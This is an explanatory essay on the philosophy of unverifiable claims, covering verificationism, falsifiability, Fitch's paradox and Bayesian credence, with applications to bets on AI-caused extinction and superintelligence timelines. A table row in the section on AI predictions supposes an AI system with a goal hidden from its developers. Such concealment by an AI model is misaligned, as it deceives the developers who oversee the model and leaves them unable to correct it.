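# Believing what cannot be checked: unverifiable claims and predictions of transformative change

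## What it means to say a claim cannot be checked

An unverifiable claim is one that nobody can show to be true, whether by observation or by proof. Some are old and important, such as the claim that the soul outlives the body, and others are trivial, such as the claim that Cleopatra had an even number of hairs on her head the morning she died. Still others concern the future, including predictions of transformative change. Transformative change means a change in human life at least as large as the industrial revolution, and it includes human extinction. People who make such predictions usually want others to act on them before anyone can know whether they are right. How much belief such a claim can deserve, if any, depends a good deal on why it cannot be checked.

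### Verifying, falsifying and confirming

To verify a claim is to use observation or proof to show that it is true, and to falsify it is to use them to show that it is false. In the strictest form of these ideas, which the philosophy lecture notes *Verificationism* (2011) give, a claim is conclusively verifiable if some set of observation statements entails it, and conclusively falsifiable if some set entails its negation. Entailment means that if the observation statements are true, the conclusion must be true.

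Evidence can confirm a claim without conclusively verifying it, because to confirm a claim is only to raise its probability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, thought that science never gets more than confirmation. A sentence about the physical world yields an unlimited number of predictions, so testing could always go on, and people stop when they are certain enough for practical purposes. On this view, everyday "verification" is very strong confirmation. The philosopher of religion John Hick (1977), in *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered*, accordingly defined verifiability as the removal of grounds for rational doubt. Hick's standard is more useful than conclusive verification, because hardly any claim about the world can be conclusively verified.

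Calling a claim uncheckable can confuse three questions: whether the claim means anything, whether it is true, and whether the evidence and arguments justify a given degree of confidence in it. For example, the claim that Cleopatra had an even number of hairs on her head has a clear meaning and is either true or false, but nobody has grounds for thinking an even number more likely than an odd one.

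H. H. Price (1969), in *Religious Belief and Empiricist Philosophy*, described two sorts of agnostic who differ on what it means to say that "God exists" cannot be checked. The older sort, for whom T. H. Huxley invented the word, agreed that the sentence is either true or false but held that the evidence could not justify a belief either way. The newer sort, influenced by philosophers who tied meaning to verification, held that the sentence states nothing, so there is nothing to suspend judgement about.

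### Five things that can stand in the way

A few claims cannot be checked for logical reasons. One example is the sentence "the number of grains in this sack is even, and no one will ever know it". If somebody knew that the whole sentence was true, they would know that the number is even, which would make the second half false. So no one can know that the sentence is true, though it may well be (if the sack burns before anyone counts the grains, say). The argument goes back to the logician Frederic Fitch. *Verificationism Revisited* adds that someone who counts the grains and gets an even number makes the sentence false by counting, but also learns that it would have been true if nobody had looked, so evidence can bear on the question even in this case.

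Physical law rules out other checks. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies away so fast that light leaving them today will never reach us. If a star in one of them exploded this morning, nobody on Earth will ever see it, although a story in which someone did would not contradict itself.

A much milder obstacle is the lack of an instrument. In the 1930s, A. J. Ayer gave the example of the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket existed that could take him there to look, but he knew what he would have to see to decide. In 1959 a Soviet probe photographed the far side, and astronomers could then study the question in the ordinary way.

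Some claims are certain to be checked, but only after people have had to act on them. Health authorities choose the strains for the northern winter's influenza vaccine around February, because manufacturers need months to produce the doses. By the time anyone knows which strains circulated, most people who wanted the vaccine have had it.

People could fully answer some questions only by running the risk they are asking about. One example is whether smoke from a large nuclear war would cool the planet enough to ruin harvests for years. Researchers can model the smoke and study big fires, but only such a war would test the answer completely.

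These last two obstacles often occur together. They concern when an answer would be available and the resources needed to get it, not whether the claim is testable in principle.

### Claims that can be checked from one side only

Some claims can be verified but not falsified, or falsified but not verified. In the simplest cases, the reason is logical. *Verificationism* uses the sentence "There is at least one red swan". A single sighting would verify it, but no finite list of white and black swans could falsify it, since the next swan might be red. Conversely, one red swan would falsify "All swans are non-red", but no number of other swans would verify it. Sentences that combine "every" with "some" can be neither verifiable nor falsifiable. Consider "every cipher will one day be broken". However many ciphers people break, another may never be broken, and one that has gone unbroken for a century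 may be broken next year.

The prediction that someone will some day build a superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) has the same form as the red swan example. If anybody builds one, the prediction is verified. Until then, nothing short of a proof that no such system is possible can show it to be wrong, because a believer can always point to the years still to come. This asymmetry comes from the words "some day". If the prediction said "before 2040" instead, it could be shown to be wrong as well as verified.

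Humans can disprove the prediction "AI will kill everyone by 2030" but not confirm it. Anyone alive after the deadline will know it was false. If it comes true, no human will be left to find out. Confirmation is still logically possible, since a visitor from another planet could do it.

Hick worked out a religious case of this kind in the 1950s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* recounts that he was replying to the logical positivists, who denied that claims beyond the reach of experience could be true or false. He accepted their standard for the sake of argument and proposed "eschatological verification", a check at the end of things. In his parable, two men travel the same road. One believes it leads to a Celestial City, and the other believes it leads nowhere. They meet the same pleasures and hardships and expect nothing different from the next mile, but when they turn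 the last corner, one of them will turn out to have been right. Hick argued that Christian belief is similar. Believers will verify it after death if it is true, but if it is false, there will be no afterlife in which to discover the mistake.

Gregory Kavka's *Eschatological Falsification* (1976) argued that, on Hick's own assumptions, the existence of the Christian God is falsifiable as well as verifiable. Kavka had found a passage in the 1957 edition of Hick's *Faith and Knowledge*, missing from the second edition, in which Hick allowed that directly meeting an all-powerful and wholly evil being could refute belief in a loving God. Kai Nielsen's *Eschatological Verification* (1963) disputed Hick's claim that theism could be verified after death. Hick had conceded that waking up after death would not be enough, since it might be just a surprising natural fact. The believer would also need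 to experience the fulfilment of God's purpose and communion with God as revealed in Christ. Nielsen objected that nobody could recognise either experience without already understanding what "God" refers to, which was the point in dispute.

Kavka's point seems right, and it limits the asymmetry to the smaller claim that Price examined, "I shall survive death." If that claim is true, each person will eventually learn that it is, but if it is false, nobody will ever learn that from experience, because no one will have experiences after death. Nielsen's objection applies well beyond theology, because a future event can settle a dispute only if the two sides can describe it beforehand in words they both understand.

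People who bet on the end of the world have had to deal with both problems. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the fear of AI is fanciful, made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. The sceptic has to pay first because he could not pay after losing. Under the terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth, and neither man may argue that they are living in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. The bettors applied Hick's standard by agreeing in advance which doubts to ignore.

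The stakes are weak evidence of how probable either man thought the disaster was. Caplan calculated that doubling his money by 2030 would be a real return of about 5.5% a year, and called it mostly a bet on interest rates. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that he has since made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. He paid $250 against $500 with the same deadline, by then less than four years away, for a return of more than 18% a year.

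### Credence and Bayes' rule

A claim that can be checked in only one direction can still have evidence for or against it that falls short of proof. Price made this point about survival after death. The dependence of consciousness on the brain counts against survival, and he thought some findings of psychical research counted for it. Putting numbers on belief helps to show how much such evidence should count. A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. It can also be written as odds, the probability that the claim is true against the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.1 becomes odds of 1 to 9.

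Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds of a hypothesis H when evidence E comes in:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

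Suppose a woman comes home after a week away and wonders whether the power failed while she was out. If it did, the fish in her freezer may have thawed and refrozen. Power cuts are rare where she lives, so she puts the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees that the oven clock is blinking. She thinks it would blink 95% of the time after a power cut and perhaps 5% of the time without one, if somebody had knocked the plug. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19, and multiplying her original odds by it gives 19 to 9, a credence of about 68%. She did not see the power fail and cannot go back to watch, but the blinking clock gives her good reason to throw out the fish.

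If the clock had been keeping time, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 to 19, and her credence would have dropped below 1%. Whenever one result of looking would raise a credence, the other result must lower it, at least a little. So any check that could confirm a claim could also disconfirm it, provided that somebody is there to notice both results, whereas a claim can be verifiable without being falsifiable.

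An open-ended prediction can become less probable over time, even though no amount of waiting can falsify it. Someone might have a credence of 0.8 that a superintelligence will be built some day, and think that if one is ever built, there is an even chance it will be by 2060. Suppose 2060 arrives without one. That outcome is half as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1 and the credence falls to about 0.67.

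The rule also shows how far apart two people can start. In another €10,000 bet with Colbourn, the sceptic in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, within five years, and gave about a 90% chance of doom if it came. The sceptic would reach even odds on extinction in any one year only after seeing evidence about ten million times more probable if extinction was coming than if it was not.

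### Where predictions about AI fall

Careful wording can make even a vague disagreement checkable. Holden Karnofsky suspected that AI would change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, and Caplan doubted it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan called this description of their disagreement "vague poetry" and gave the literal terms of their bet. Under one of them, Karnofsky wins if real gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, reaches at least four times a stated baseline by the end of 2044.

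| Claim | What stands in the way | Can anyone verify it? | Can anyone falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of grains in this sack is even, and no one will ever know it | Logic | No | Yes, by counting |
| A star exploded today in a galaxy whose light can no longer reach Earth | Physical law | No one on Earth | No one on Earth |
| This AI system has a goal that it hides from its developers | Present instruments | In principle, with better ones | In principle, with better ones |
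| World product will pass the Caplan–Karnofsky threshold by the end of 2044 | The answer comes after decisions are due | Yes | Yes, by waiting |
| Someone will build a superintelligence some day | The answer may come after decisions are due | Yes, if someone builds one | No, as there is always a later day |
| AI will kill everyone by 2030 | The full test is the harm itself | No survivor can | Yes, by waiting |

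Only the claims about the grains and the star are impossible to check as a matter of logic or physical law. Most disputed predictions about AI resemble the other four claims. They concern what machines will be able to do, by when, and what will happen to people as a result, and somebody could in principle observe all of these. Claims about whether an AI system feels anything may be an exception. The rest are hard to check because the instruments do not exist yet, because the answer will come after governments and companies have had to choose, or because finding out means living through the event.

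## Whether an uncheckable claim says anything

In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists whose movement is known as logical positivism, argued that a statement nobody could ever test asserts nothing, so there is nothing to believe. If they were right, it makes no sense to ask how much credence such a statement deserves.

The members disagreed about what they were proposing. According to Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, some had a theory of what a sentence's meaning is, while others wanted only a criterion for telling which sentences state something. Both groups meant cognitive meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that makes it true or false. They did not deny that a prayer or a poem can move people.

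### The case for demanding a test

Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, started from ordinary failures to understand. In *Meaning and verification* (1936), he imagined a friend asking to be taken to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. Schlick would understand each word but not know where to take him, because nobody has defined "three times as blue". The friend could give the phrase a meaning by naming a physical condition of the sky for it to describe.

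Schlick thought that explaining a sentence always means saying which circumstances would make it true and which would make it false. People can explain words with other words for a while, but eventually somebody has to point at something or put the word to use, as when a child learns "blue" from a blue object. So a full explanation of a sentence already includes what experience would verify it, and someone who can't give one hasn't yet told others what to believe.

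The demand can be productive in science. Schlick's best example was Einstein, who asked what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time and answered by describing how one would establish that they did. Physicists had talked about events happening "at the same time" for centuries without noticing that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events did so and both be correct.

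Schlick's rule was also more permissive than its reputation suggests. He required only that a test be possible in principle, meaning that someone could describe it without contradiction, even if the laws of nature forbade it. He expressly allowed tests that would need light to travel faster than it does, so a claim that a star is exploding today in a galaxy whose light can no longer reach Earth counts as meaningful. The rule also allows testing a prediction by waiting. Some twenty years before Hick, Schlick wrote that you could test survival after death by waiting until you die. He concluded that every meaningful question can be answered in principle, since a person who cannot say what would count as an answer has not asked a question.

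Uebel reports that Carnap wanted a narrower rule, under which the laws of nature must permit the test. Schlick's version seems better, because people know whether a sentence makes sense before they investigate it, whereas finding out what the laws of nature permit takes research.

A. J. Ayer brought these ideas to English readers in 1936. In *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1952 edition), he separated what people can verify in practice from what they could verify in principle, and used the far side of the moon to show that a claim need only be verifiable in principle to have meaning. He also distinguished a strong sense of "verifiable", in which experience could settle a claim conclusively, from a weak sense, in which experience could make it probable. The strong sense would make "arsenic is poisonous" meaningless, because no finite number of poisonings covers every case, and it would make all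 historical claims meaningless too. Some positivists accepted this result for scientific laws and called them an important type of nonsense. Ayer thought this was a hedge and chose the weak sense.

A claim passes Ayer's test if some possible observation would bear on it. Claims about laws, history and distant galaxies all pass. His example of a claim that fails came from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, who wrote that the Absolute (roughly, reality as a single whole) "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not conceive of an observation that would help anyone decide whether this is true.

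### How the rule broke down

Ayer had trouble defining exactly when an observation bears on a claim. He first proposed that a sentence has meaning if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that every sentence passes this test. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together entail "this is red", which the premise does not entail alone.

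In the second edition (1946), Ayer restricted which extra premises could be used. The lecture notes *Verificationism* give his new definitions. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with some observation statements it entails another observation statement that they do not entail alone. A statement is indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of those premises must be true by definition, directly verifiable, or indirectly verifiable on independent grounds. A sentence has meaning if it is verifiable in either way.

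Three years later the logician Alonzo Church published a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949), with a proof that the repair had failed. The proof needs three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let $p$ be "the lamp is on", $q$ "the cat is asleep" and $r$ "it is raining", and let $s$ be any sentence at all, such as "the Absolute is lazy". Church built this compound:

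$$(\neg p \wedge q) \vee (r \wedge \neg s)$$

In words, either the lamp is off and the cat is asleep, or it is raining and the Absolute is not lazy.

1. Add the premise that the lamp is on. This rules out the left half, so it must be raining. "The lamp is on" does not entail rain by itself, so the compound is directly verifiable.
2. Now add "the Absolute is lazy" to the compound instead. This rules out the right half, so the cat must be asleep. If the compound does not entail that by itself, "the Absolute is lazy" has helped a directly verifiable premise to yield a new observation. It is therefore indirectly verifiable and counts as meaningful.
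3. For some choices of $s$, the compound might entail $q$ by itself. In that case its right half, $r \wedge \neg s$, must entail $q$. Since $r$ does not entail $q$ alone, $\neg s$ is directly verifiable. A sentence has meaning if its denial does, so $s$ gets in again.

Nothing in the proof depends on what $s$ is about, so Ayer's criterion excludes practically nothing.

Philosophers have kept trying to repair the verifiability criterion. Leitgeb (2023), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, replaces deduction with probability, so that a sentence is meaningful if it makes a certain kind of difference to probabilities. He argues that such a criterion follows from plausible assumptions about meaning and confirmation. But whether a sentence passes depends on the language and probabilities one starts with. Two people who disagree about whether a claim is empty may well start from different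 probabilities, in which case the criterion could not settle their argument.

Another objection was that the principle fails its own test. The positivists allowed two kinds of meaningful statement, those that experience can test and those that are true or false by definition. The philosopher A. C. Ewing pointed out in 1937 that the claim that only these statements have meaning seems to be neither kind. No experiment bears on it, and it does not merely report how people use the word "meaning". Carnap avoided the objection by treating the principle as a convention, which is neither true nor false. But a convention binds only the people who adopt it, and Bradley's admirers had no reason to adopt this one.

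The objection that did most to change how philosophers think about testing came from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued early in the twentieth century that a physicist can never test one hypothesis in isolation. For example, if the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Sixteenth-century astronomers could see no shift, but this counted against a moving Earth only for those who also assumed that the stars were fairly close. Followers of Copernicus replied that the stars must be enormously far away. They were correct, though their reply could easily have passed for an excuse. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a star, and it was far too small for the earlier instruments to detect.

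In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the point from physics to all beliefs. He wrote that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". When an observation conflicts with what someone believes, some belief has to change, but the observation does not determine which one. A sufficiently determined person can hold on to any statement, if necessary by claiming to have hallucinated. If this is right, a single sentence has no verifying experiences of its own, and Schlick was wrong to identify its meaning with a method of verifying it.

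Quine thought that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses will stop believing there are any there, rather than revise their beliefs about physics. So people can usually test one claim if they agree on the rest. This is harder in practice when the two sides of a dispute also disagree about the background beliefs.

### Popper asked a different question

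Karl Popper knew members of the Vienna Circle but never joined it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science if some possible observation would conflict with it. He meant this criterion, falsifiability, to separate science from everything else, so Uebel leaves him out of the history of verificationism. People often mistake falsifiability for a rival test of meaning.

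An unfalsifiable claim can be meaningful and true, just as a falsifiable one, such as "the moon is made of cheese", can be false. "There is at least one red swan" is not falsifiable, but it would be true if a red swan were living undiscovered on some island. Popper counted atomism among the ideas that began as metaphysics and later entered science. For more than two thousand years nobody could test whether matter consists of atoms, but the claim that it does was already meaningful and true.

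Unfalsifiability is therefore a poor reason to call a claim false or empty. But if an unfalsifiable claim is false, observation may never correct the people who believe it. Popper knew that people can protect even a falsifiable theory by adjusting other assumptions, as Duhem had said, so he added a rule that scientists should not rescue a theory with changes that make it harder to test. Ewing's objection has little force here, because a rule about what counts as science need not be part of science.

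### Dummett's brave man

The British philosopher Michael Dummett offered a more careful reason for tying meaning to evidence. Wright (1982), in *Anti-Realist Semantics*, traces the argument mainly to the papers that Dummett collected in *Truth and Other Enigmas*. Dummett started from the idea that people must be able to show what they understand by how they use language. Otherwise, nobody could teach a word or find out whether two speakers mean the same thing by it. If understanding "the soup is salty" consists in knowing what would make it true, a person can show this by tasting the soup and agreeing or disagreeing.

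Even when nobody could recognise that a sentence is true, a speaker can show that they know what would count as evidence for it and what follows from it. But nothing else they do could show that they also know what it would be for the sentence to be true when all the evidence is missing. Setting out the challenge, Wright asks why anyone should then describe the speaker's understanding as knowledge of what would make the sentence true.

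In his 1959 paper "Truth", Dummett gave the example of Jones, a man now dead who never faced danger. To call Jones brave is to say that he would have acted bravely if he had faced danger. Suppose that nothing anyone could learn about Jones would give grounds for asserting or denying this. Dummett thought that anyone who still insists Jones must have been either brave or not brave is relying on a hidden fact about his character whose only role is to make the claim true or false.

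Dummett concluded, more mildly than Ayer, that the sentence about Jones is not nonsense, but that nobody has a right to assume it is either true or false. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) gives the general reasoning. If a statement can be true only when somebody could in principle know it, and there is no guarantee that anyone could know either the statement or its denial, then there is no guarantee that either is true.

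Realists, who hold that a statement can be true whether or not anyone could find out, have a good reply. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had earlier held a view close to Dummett's, gave it in his 1994 Dewey Lectures. Wright quotes his example, the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". A Massachusetts jury acquitted Borden in 1893, but the sentence may be true even though nobody will ever establish it. If it is true, that is simply because she killed them, and it takes no magical power of mind to understand that some killers escape detection. A realist can also meet the demand that people show their understanding in how they use words. People show that they understand "killed", "parents" and "axe" in cases that anyone can check, and they combine the words in the usual way when the evidence is gone.

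This is convincing about Lizzie Borden and less so about Jones. The killings happened at a particular place and time, and anyone in the room would have seen who committed them. In Jones's case there was no event to see. His temperament or his brain may have settled how he would have behaved, in which case the sentence about him is true or false. If nothing settled it, it is hard to see what could make the sentence true or false, and Dummett seems right not to assume that it is either. Uncheckable claims about what has happened or will happen are mostly like the one about Borden. Claims about what would have happened are often more like the one about Jones. An example is the claim that Europe would have avoided a general war if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo.

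### Truths that nobody can know

The sack of grain that nobody ever counts is a problem for any view that ties truth to possible knowledge. Fitch's proof starts by assuming that every truth is one that somebody could know, and concludes that every truth is one that somebody does know. Let $Kp$ mean "somebody, at some time, knows that $p$", and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is possible that".

1. $p \rightarrow \Diamond Kp$, for every statement $p$. This is the assumption that every truth can be known.
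2. $q \wedge \neg Kq$. Suppose that $q$ is true and nobody ever knows it.
3. $\Diamond K(q \wedge \neg Kq)$. Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 somebody could know it.
4. $\Diamond (Kq \wedge K\neg Kq)$. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them.
5. $\Diamond (Kq \wedge \neg Kq)$. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if somebody knows that nobody ever knows $q$, then nobody ever does.
6. $\neg (q \wedge \neg Kq)$. Line 5 calls a contradiction possible, which it is not. Anyone who keeps line 1 must therefore give up line 2.
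7. $q \rightarrow Kq$. If $q$ is true, somebody at some time knows it. Since $q$ could be any statement, every truth is known.

The conclusion is absurd, because many sacks have burned without anyone knowing whether they held an even number of grains. The natural response is to reject line 1 and accept that there are truths nobody can know. Someone who agrees with Dummett might instead object to the last step, which needs classical logic. In the weaker logic they tend to prefer, line 6 gives only $q \rightarrow \neg\neg Kq$, meaning that if $q$ is true, it cannot be that nobody ever knows it. *Verificationism Revisited* reasonably calls this almost as objectionable.

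The truths that Fitch proved unknowable are peculiar. Somebody could have counted the grains and learned that the number was even, but nobody could have known the longer sentence "the number is even and no one will ever know it". The proof gives no reason to think it impossible to know whether God exists or whether people survive death.

It also leaves room for justified belief in an unknowable truth, because line 5 depends on the fact that nobody can know a falsehood, and people can justifiably believe falsehoods. Suppose an uncounted sack of rice is about to burn. A bystander has a credence of 0.99 that the number of grains is not an exact multiple of 100, and the same credence that nobody will ever find out. By the rules of probability, the bystander's credence that both are true must be at least 0.98. If both are true, nobody can know that they are (assuming high probability alone is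 not enough for knowledge), but the bystander has excellent reason to believe it.

However, nobody can be both correct and justified in believing the related sentence "the number is even, and nobody ever has good reason to believe it". A good reason to believe the whole sentence would also be a good reason to believe the first half, which would make the second half false.

### A modern defence, and its price

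*Verificationism Revisited* argues that a weaker verification principle can survive all these objections. In this version, a statement has meaning if and only if it is logically possible for somebody to have a justified opinion, even a partial one, about whether it is true. Grounds for the opinion may include simplicity, explanatory power and, for philosophical claims, thought experiments. The principle passes its own test because people can argue for and against it as they do with any other philosophical doctrine. Fitch's proof does not refute it, because having an opinion on every statement does not require that every truth be knowable.

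The drawback is that nobody can use the principle to show that a claim is meaningless. Consider the claim that everything in the universe, rulers included, shrank by half last night. To work out that no measurement would reveal the change, a person has to reason that the rulers would have shrunk too, which requires understanding the claim. So anyone who calls the claim meaningless because it is untestable has already shown that it has meaning. The paper's own view is that evidence does bear on the shrinking claim, since the supposition that nothing shrank is simpler. With real gibberish, such as "colourless green ideas sleep furiously", people first see that it is gibberish and then infer that no test exists.

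That seems right as a criticism of Ayer, who wanted to dismiss whole branches of philosophy. It is a weaker objection to Schlick's question of what would be different if the claim were true. A speaker who cannot answer may discover that they had nothing definite in mind, though failing to answer does not prove this.

In his 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky advised people to ask what each of their beliefs leads them to expect, and above all what it leads them not to expect, though he has also argued that this question has limits. His example of a belief that fails this test is that a certain novelist is a "post-utopian". Students can learn to repeat this in an exam without expecting anything in particular from the novels.

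In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that a claim can mean something even if it makes no difference to anyone's experience. One example was the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but it describes a way the particles could have been arranged, and it is false. Another example, which he took to be true, was the claim that a spaceship does not vanish when it crosses the horizon beyond which its light can never return to us.

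The two positions are compatible if the earlier one is advice about which beliefs are worth having and the later one is about which claims are meaningful. Yudkowsky suggested judging whether a claim is meaningful by causation instead of experience. The claim must concern things that a person can reach by tracing causes and effects. Someone who saw the shipyard can trace the chain back from their eyes to the yard, then forward to the ship its workers built. By contrast, "post-utopian" connects only with "colonial alienation", another phrase from the same lectures. Several readers objected that causation may be a tool used by people with limited knowledge, not something the universe is made of. The suggestion also fits mathematics badly, because numbers do not cause anything.

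### The test of content that survives

We can keep what is right in Schlick and Yudkowsky without a theory of causation. A claim about the world has content if someone who understands it can describe, without contradiction, how things would be if it were true and if it were false, and can connect both descriptions to things people already know how to talk about. The descriptions may include things nobody will ever see. The claims about the cake in the Sun, Lizzie Borden's guilt and Jones's courage all pass easily. Bradley's sentence fails until someone explains how a world whose Absolute did not enter into evolution would differ from this one. Ayer allowed that Bradley might have meant something he had failed to communicate.

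Because evidence tests a claim together with other assumptions, the speaker should also state those assumptions in advance. Suppose a dowser tells a farmer there is water under a field. If the well is dry at thirty metres, the dowser can say that the water lies deeper, and if it is dry at a hundred, that the drilling has diverted it. Either reply might be true, as the Copernicans' was. But if no result would lead him to admit a mistake, he has not told the farmer anything about the field.

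Claims that pass can still differ greatly in how much they rule out, which affects how strongly evidence can support them. If a claim entails an observation and someone then makes that observation, then by Bayes' rule the claim's new probability is its previous probability divided by the previous probability of the observation. If nine in ten wells in the valley strike water anyway, a dowsing theory that predicts only "water" becomes about 1.1 times as probable when the drill finds some. If the theory correctly predicts the depth to the nearest metre, and the farmer had given that result one chance in fifty, the theory becomes fifty times as probable.

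Passing the test is no reason to believe a claim. Everyone understands the claim about the cake, but should give it a credence very close to zero. Some philosophers would withhold belief from much more plausible claims. Bas van Fraassen, for example, takes sentences about electrons to be true or false, but holds that a scientist can accept and use a theory containing them without believing its claims about things too small to see.

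## How evidence for a law supports consequences nobody can observe

If somebody sends a single photon, a particle of light, towards one of the voids between clusters of galaxies, it will probably never hit anything. Eventually the expansion of the universe will carry it across a horizon, and nothing that happens to it after that can affect anyone on Earth. In his 2008 essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be silly to believe the photon disappears when it crosses that horizon.

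Yudkowsky's reason was that the photon's survival follows from equations about light that people already believe, so nobody has to believe in it as a separate fact. People believe those equations because they are the simplest they could find that fit a huge number of observations. He called this belief in the "implied invisible". Someone who thought, for no reason, that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out would believe in an "additional invisible", an unseen event that no tested law implies. He advised leaving the probability of such events unchanged and doubted that they were worth thinking about at all.

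### The photon in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much of our confidence in a law's unobservable consequences comes from the evidence. For example, we can compare three hypotheses about light. L is the law that photons keep travelling until something absorbs them. L* agrees with L about everything anyone can observe, but adds that photons vanish when they cross the horizon. R is a rival law that says every photon vanishes after about a billion years. Our evidence is that telescopes detect plenty of light that seems to have travelled for much longer than that.

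| Hypothesis | Prior credence | Probability of the evidence | Product | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: photons persist | 0.300 | 0.9 | 0.27000 | 0.965 |
| L*: photons vanish at the horizon | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.00270 | 0.010 |
| R: photons wear out | 0.697 | 0.01 | 0.00697 | 0.025 |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by 0.27967, the sum of all three products. The credence that the photon survives has risen from 0.30 to 0.965, although nobody has seen a photon beyond the horizon.

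The evidence raised the probability of L* by the same factor as that of L, so L is still 100 times as probable as L*. More observations of this kind would push the probability of R towards zero and that of L towards 100/101, or about 0.990, but no higher. Someone who started with L and L* equally probable, at 0.1515 each, would now give each a probability of about 0.49, and no telescope observation could raise their credence in the photon's survival above one half. So the evidence is a good reason to reject R, but the preference for L over L* comes entirely from the prior.

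### What could justify the prior

The obvious answer is that L is simpler, but people have measured simplicity in different ways. Yudkowsky recalled reading, in a source he could not find, that critics once used Occam's razor (the advice not to multiply entities without need) against the idea that the Milky Way is made of a vast number of stars. Those critics counted objects, but Yudkowsky proposed counting laws instead. Adding a rule about when photons vanish makes the equations longer, while adding a billion galaxies that obey the same equations does not.

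Ray Solomonoff gave this idea a mathematical form in the 1960s. He represented each hypothesis as a computer program in zeros and ones and gave a program $n$ bits long a weight of $2^{-n}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. A ratio of 100 to 1 corresponds to fewer than seven extra bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. If the exception in L* took 40 bits to write, L would start out about a trillion times as probable as L*.

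Some of the essay's readers objected that a program cannot predict anything without the starting positions of the particles, so those positions are as much a part of the message as the laws. Yudkowsky had already allowed that extra particles count against a theory if its predictions depend on exactly where they are. This matters when comparing a small universe with a large one, but much less here, because L and L* start with the same particles.

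A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs provably differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. As evidence accumulates, a fixed difference eventually stops mattering. But the dispute between L and L* is entirely about a fixed difference, and somebody could design a language in which including the exception takes fewer bits than leaving it out. Solomonoff also built his measure to predict observations, and L and L* predict the same ones. To apply his measure to the far side of the horizon, we must also assume that the best program describes the world and not only what people see of it.

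Yudkowsky also said that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. One reader replied that physicists believe in conservation because it has held wherever they checked, and all those checks fit L* equally well. The reader was right, because Yudkowsky's argument assumes the point in dispute, that energy stays constant even where nobody can check.

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as simple, simple theories might not be true more often than complex ones. *Occam's Razor* says that experience flatly contradicts the idea that they are, and instead favours the philosopher Kevin Kelly's argument that people who stick to the simplest theory compatible with their evidence reach the truth faster. That is a good reason to prefer simple theories during an inquiry, but it does not help with the photon, because no further evidence could correct someone who chose wrongly between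 L and L*.

A better defense of the prior is that people also need it for predictions they will be able to check. *Beyond Falsifiability* (Carroll, 2018) compares general relativity with a theory that is identical except that gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. All the evidence to date supports both theories equally, and both are equally falsifiable, yet every sensible physicist thinks the second is extremely unlikely. Anyone who refuses to rank L above L* because the evidence for them is equal should also have no opinion about which way things will fall in 2101. Belief in the photon therefore takes no more trust in simplicity than people already need to make plans. This doesn't prove that the trust is justified, but withholding it only from the photon requires a further argument.

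The prior also has to cover more than one exception. Photons might vanish one light year past the horizon, or two, or three. Suppose there are fifty such laws with a prior of 0.003 each, which leaves 0.55 for R. After the same evidence, the credence in L is only about 0.66, because the fifty exceptions have a combined credence of nearly a third. The exceptions must therefore be improbable together as well as individually, which people seldom check when they dismiss far-fetched alternatives one at a time.

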